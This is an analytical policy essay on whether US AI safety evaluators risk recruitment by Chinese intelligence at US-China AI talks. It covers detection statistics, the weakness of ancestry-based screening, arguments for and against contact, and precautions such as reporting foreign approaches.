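A hypothetical example shows how little the absence of known recruits can prove. Suppose 300 evaluators have attended such meetings, no recruits among them are publicly known, and any given recruit would have a 20 percent chance of becoming publicly known. Let *n* be the number of participants, *d* the chance of detection and *p* the unknown chance that a participant becomes a recruit. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about no recruits is (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this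 chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/(*n* × *d*), which is the 95 percent upper bound on *p*. In this example, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.2), or 5 percent of participants.

In the example, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.2), or 5 percent. At that rate, about 15 of the 300 participants would be recruits, and the public would know of three on average. Hearing of none would be surprising, so the record is evidence against a rate above 5 percent. But 15 spies among 300 evaluators would be a disaster, and the record cannot rule out a smaller number. A clean record is also what we would expect if there were no spies. For a single delegation of 30, the bound is nearly 50 percent, so its clean record would be very weak evidence.

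The 20 percent chance of detection may be too high for recent meetings, because spies can go undiscovered for a long time. Victor Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, worked for Cuba for more than four decades before he went to prison, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the upper bound for the 300 participants would be 20 percent.

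Even a much longer record might not reveal the risk that the meetings add. Suppose an evaluator who stays home has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a recruit, and attending a meeting doubles it. With the same 20 percent chance of detection, the public would hear of no recruits among 300 participants about 89 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if the meetings added no risk.

Critics of the talks face the same difficulty. If the FBI arrested a participant for spying, the arrest would show that a participant can be a spy, but not that she was recruited through the meeting. To establish that, investigators would still need to know how she was first approached.

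### Why screening would mostly catch the innocent

An agency that couldn't measure the risk might try to identify risky people before a meeting. In a second invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 staff, one of whom is a recruit. Its screen catches 90 percent of recruits and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average it will flag 0.9 recruits and about 50 innocent people, so under 2 percent of the people it flags will be recruits.

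Because recruits are so rare, even the screen's small error rate among the other 999 people produces far more false flags than correct ones. Investigators could still use it to decide where to look more closely. If the laboratory barred all flagged employees from meetings, it would exclude about 50 loyal employees for each recruit, and one time in ten it would still send the recruit.

Ancestry would be a far worse screen. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 staff are of Chinese heritage and there is a 60 percent chance that the recruit is among them, twice their share of the staff. If the laboratory excluded all 300, each person excluded would have only a 1 in 500 chance of being the recruit, and the laboratory would still miss the recruit 40 percent of the time. An intelligence service that knew about the policy could make the screen even less useful by approaching only the other staff.

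Chinese intelligence often looks for people with ties to the country, as Xu Yanjun did, so heritage may be slightly informative. But Chinese officers have also recruited Americans with no Chinese heritage, including Mallory and Glenn Duffie Shriver. Shriver, who had studied in Shanghai, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to join the CIA. He pleaded guilty in 2010. Charles Lieber and James Patrick Lewis, who are also not of Chinese descent, both concealed Thousand Talents contracts, though neither was charged with spying.

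The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says its concern is with China's government and intelligence services, not with the Chinese people or Chinese Americans. Screening participants by ancestry would contradict that and would probably add to the fear that earlier investigations caused among scientists nobody had accused. It would also exclude many of the Americans who can follow what Chinese delegates say to one another in Mandarin.

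Conduct can be a better guide because some conduct is rare among innocent people, and a low rate of false alarms matters more here than a high rate of detection. Suppose the laboratory looked only for secret payments from foreign contacts, and this caught half of recruits but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 other people. About a third of those flagged would be recruits.

### The case for restricting contact and the case for meeting

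Many people doubt the value of the official talks, but no prominent official seems to have said publicly that evaluators should stay away because China might recruit them. In May 2026, Semafor found that disagreement over whether a dialogue would help or backfire did not follow party lines. The Carnegie Endowment considers some skepticism appropriate because the Geneva meeting achieved so little. It also opposes trading advanced chips to China for promises about safety.

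The risk of recruitment is still a serious argument for restricting contact. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the July hearing that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. If so, introducing more evaluators to Chinese officials now would expose them before anyone was ready to protect them. The two governments could exchange many testing practices in writing, so sending evaluators in person might add little, while one recruit could leak flaws for years. RAND suggests a milder restriction for a different reason. To avoid helping China build more capable models, it says, the United States might be safer discussing subjects such as incident reporting instead of cooperating on technical work.

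But RAND doesn't want to end contact between experts. The United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. These devices prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to RAND, earlier contacts between the two countries helped make the sharing possible, while a lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. If AI follows the same pattern, evaluators who have never met will find it harder to work together in an emergency.

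Some former officials argue that Washington would also learn about China from the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going." She asked whether the United States really wanted to give up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. On this view, Americans could study Chinese evaluators at the same meetings where Chinese officials study American ones.

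Chu's argument is stronger if China sends people who know how its models work and lets them speak. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts. They would limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has also proposed regular discussions between officials and technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Regular meetings would make the talks more useful, but they would also give a recruiter more time with the same people.

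Others emphasize the danger to both countries. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (quoted in Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). The Quincy Institute, a think tank that generally favors diplomacy, argues in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* that blanket limits on scientific contact now hurt the United States because China leads in much of science. By its count, the number of papers with both American and Chinese coauthors has fallen by about 20 percent in recent years.

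Some Chinese organizations are also cautious about contact. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting group of advisers to Congress in July 2026. The United States was then accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models, so the companies may have been angry or worried about legal trouble rather than afraid of spies. Either way, the advisers did not get the visibility that Chu hopes for.

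On present evidence, recruitment is a weaker reason to avoid meetings than the leakage that worries RAND. Chinese recruiters could still write to American evaluators if the two governments cancelled their talks. The United States has fewer substitutes for learning directly from Chinese testers what went wrong in their laboratories, although it can read their papers and test the models they release. This judgment would change if the meetings produced nothing useful, because even a small added risk would then be too much. It would also change for an evaluator with especially sensitive knowledge if a colleague could take her place with little loss.

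Some proposals would treat contacts differently depending on their subject. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes that scientists sort collaborations by security risk instead of treating all work with China as suspect. For evaluators, agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident would presumably carry much less risk than discussing a safeguard flaw that a company had not yet fixed.

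### Precautions the evidence supports

The known cases give good reasons for evaluators to report foreign contacts. If Zheng had told GE about his invitation, someone in its security office might have asked why a university wanted details of GE's designs. Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, tells people who receive suspicious approaches to contact their organization's security office (*Professional networking sites and online job platforms*, 2026). A reporting rule would not have stopped Mallory, but when honest colleagues routinely report their contacts, a hidden contact is stronger evidence of wrongdoing.

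Evaluators should also disclose offers of jobs, lectures and consulting work, including those they turn down. An employer who knows about an offer from Shenzhen can treat it as ordinary competition for staff, and can ask who is paying before an evaluator accepts a lecture fee. This works only if people can report an offer without coming under suspicion, because an evaluator who expects to lose her job over an unsolicited email has good reason to delete it.

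Follow-up deserves more attention than the meeting itself, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises travelers to notice who wants further contact. Friendly messages after a conference are normal, and most will come from people with ordinary reasons for writing, such as wanting a copy of the slides. The warning signs from the known cases, such as an offer of money or a request for secrecy, could come years later from someone who was not at the meeting, after the evaluator has left the job that made her of interest.
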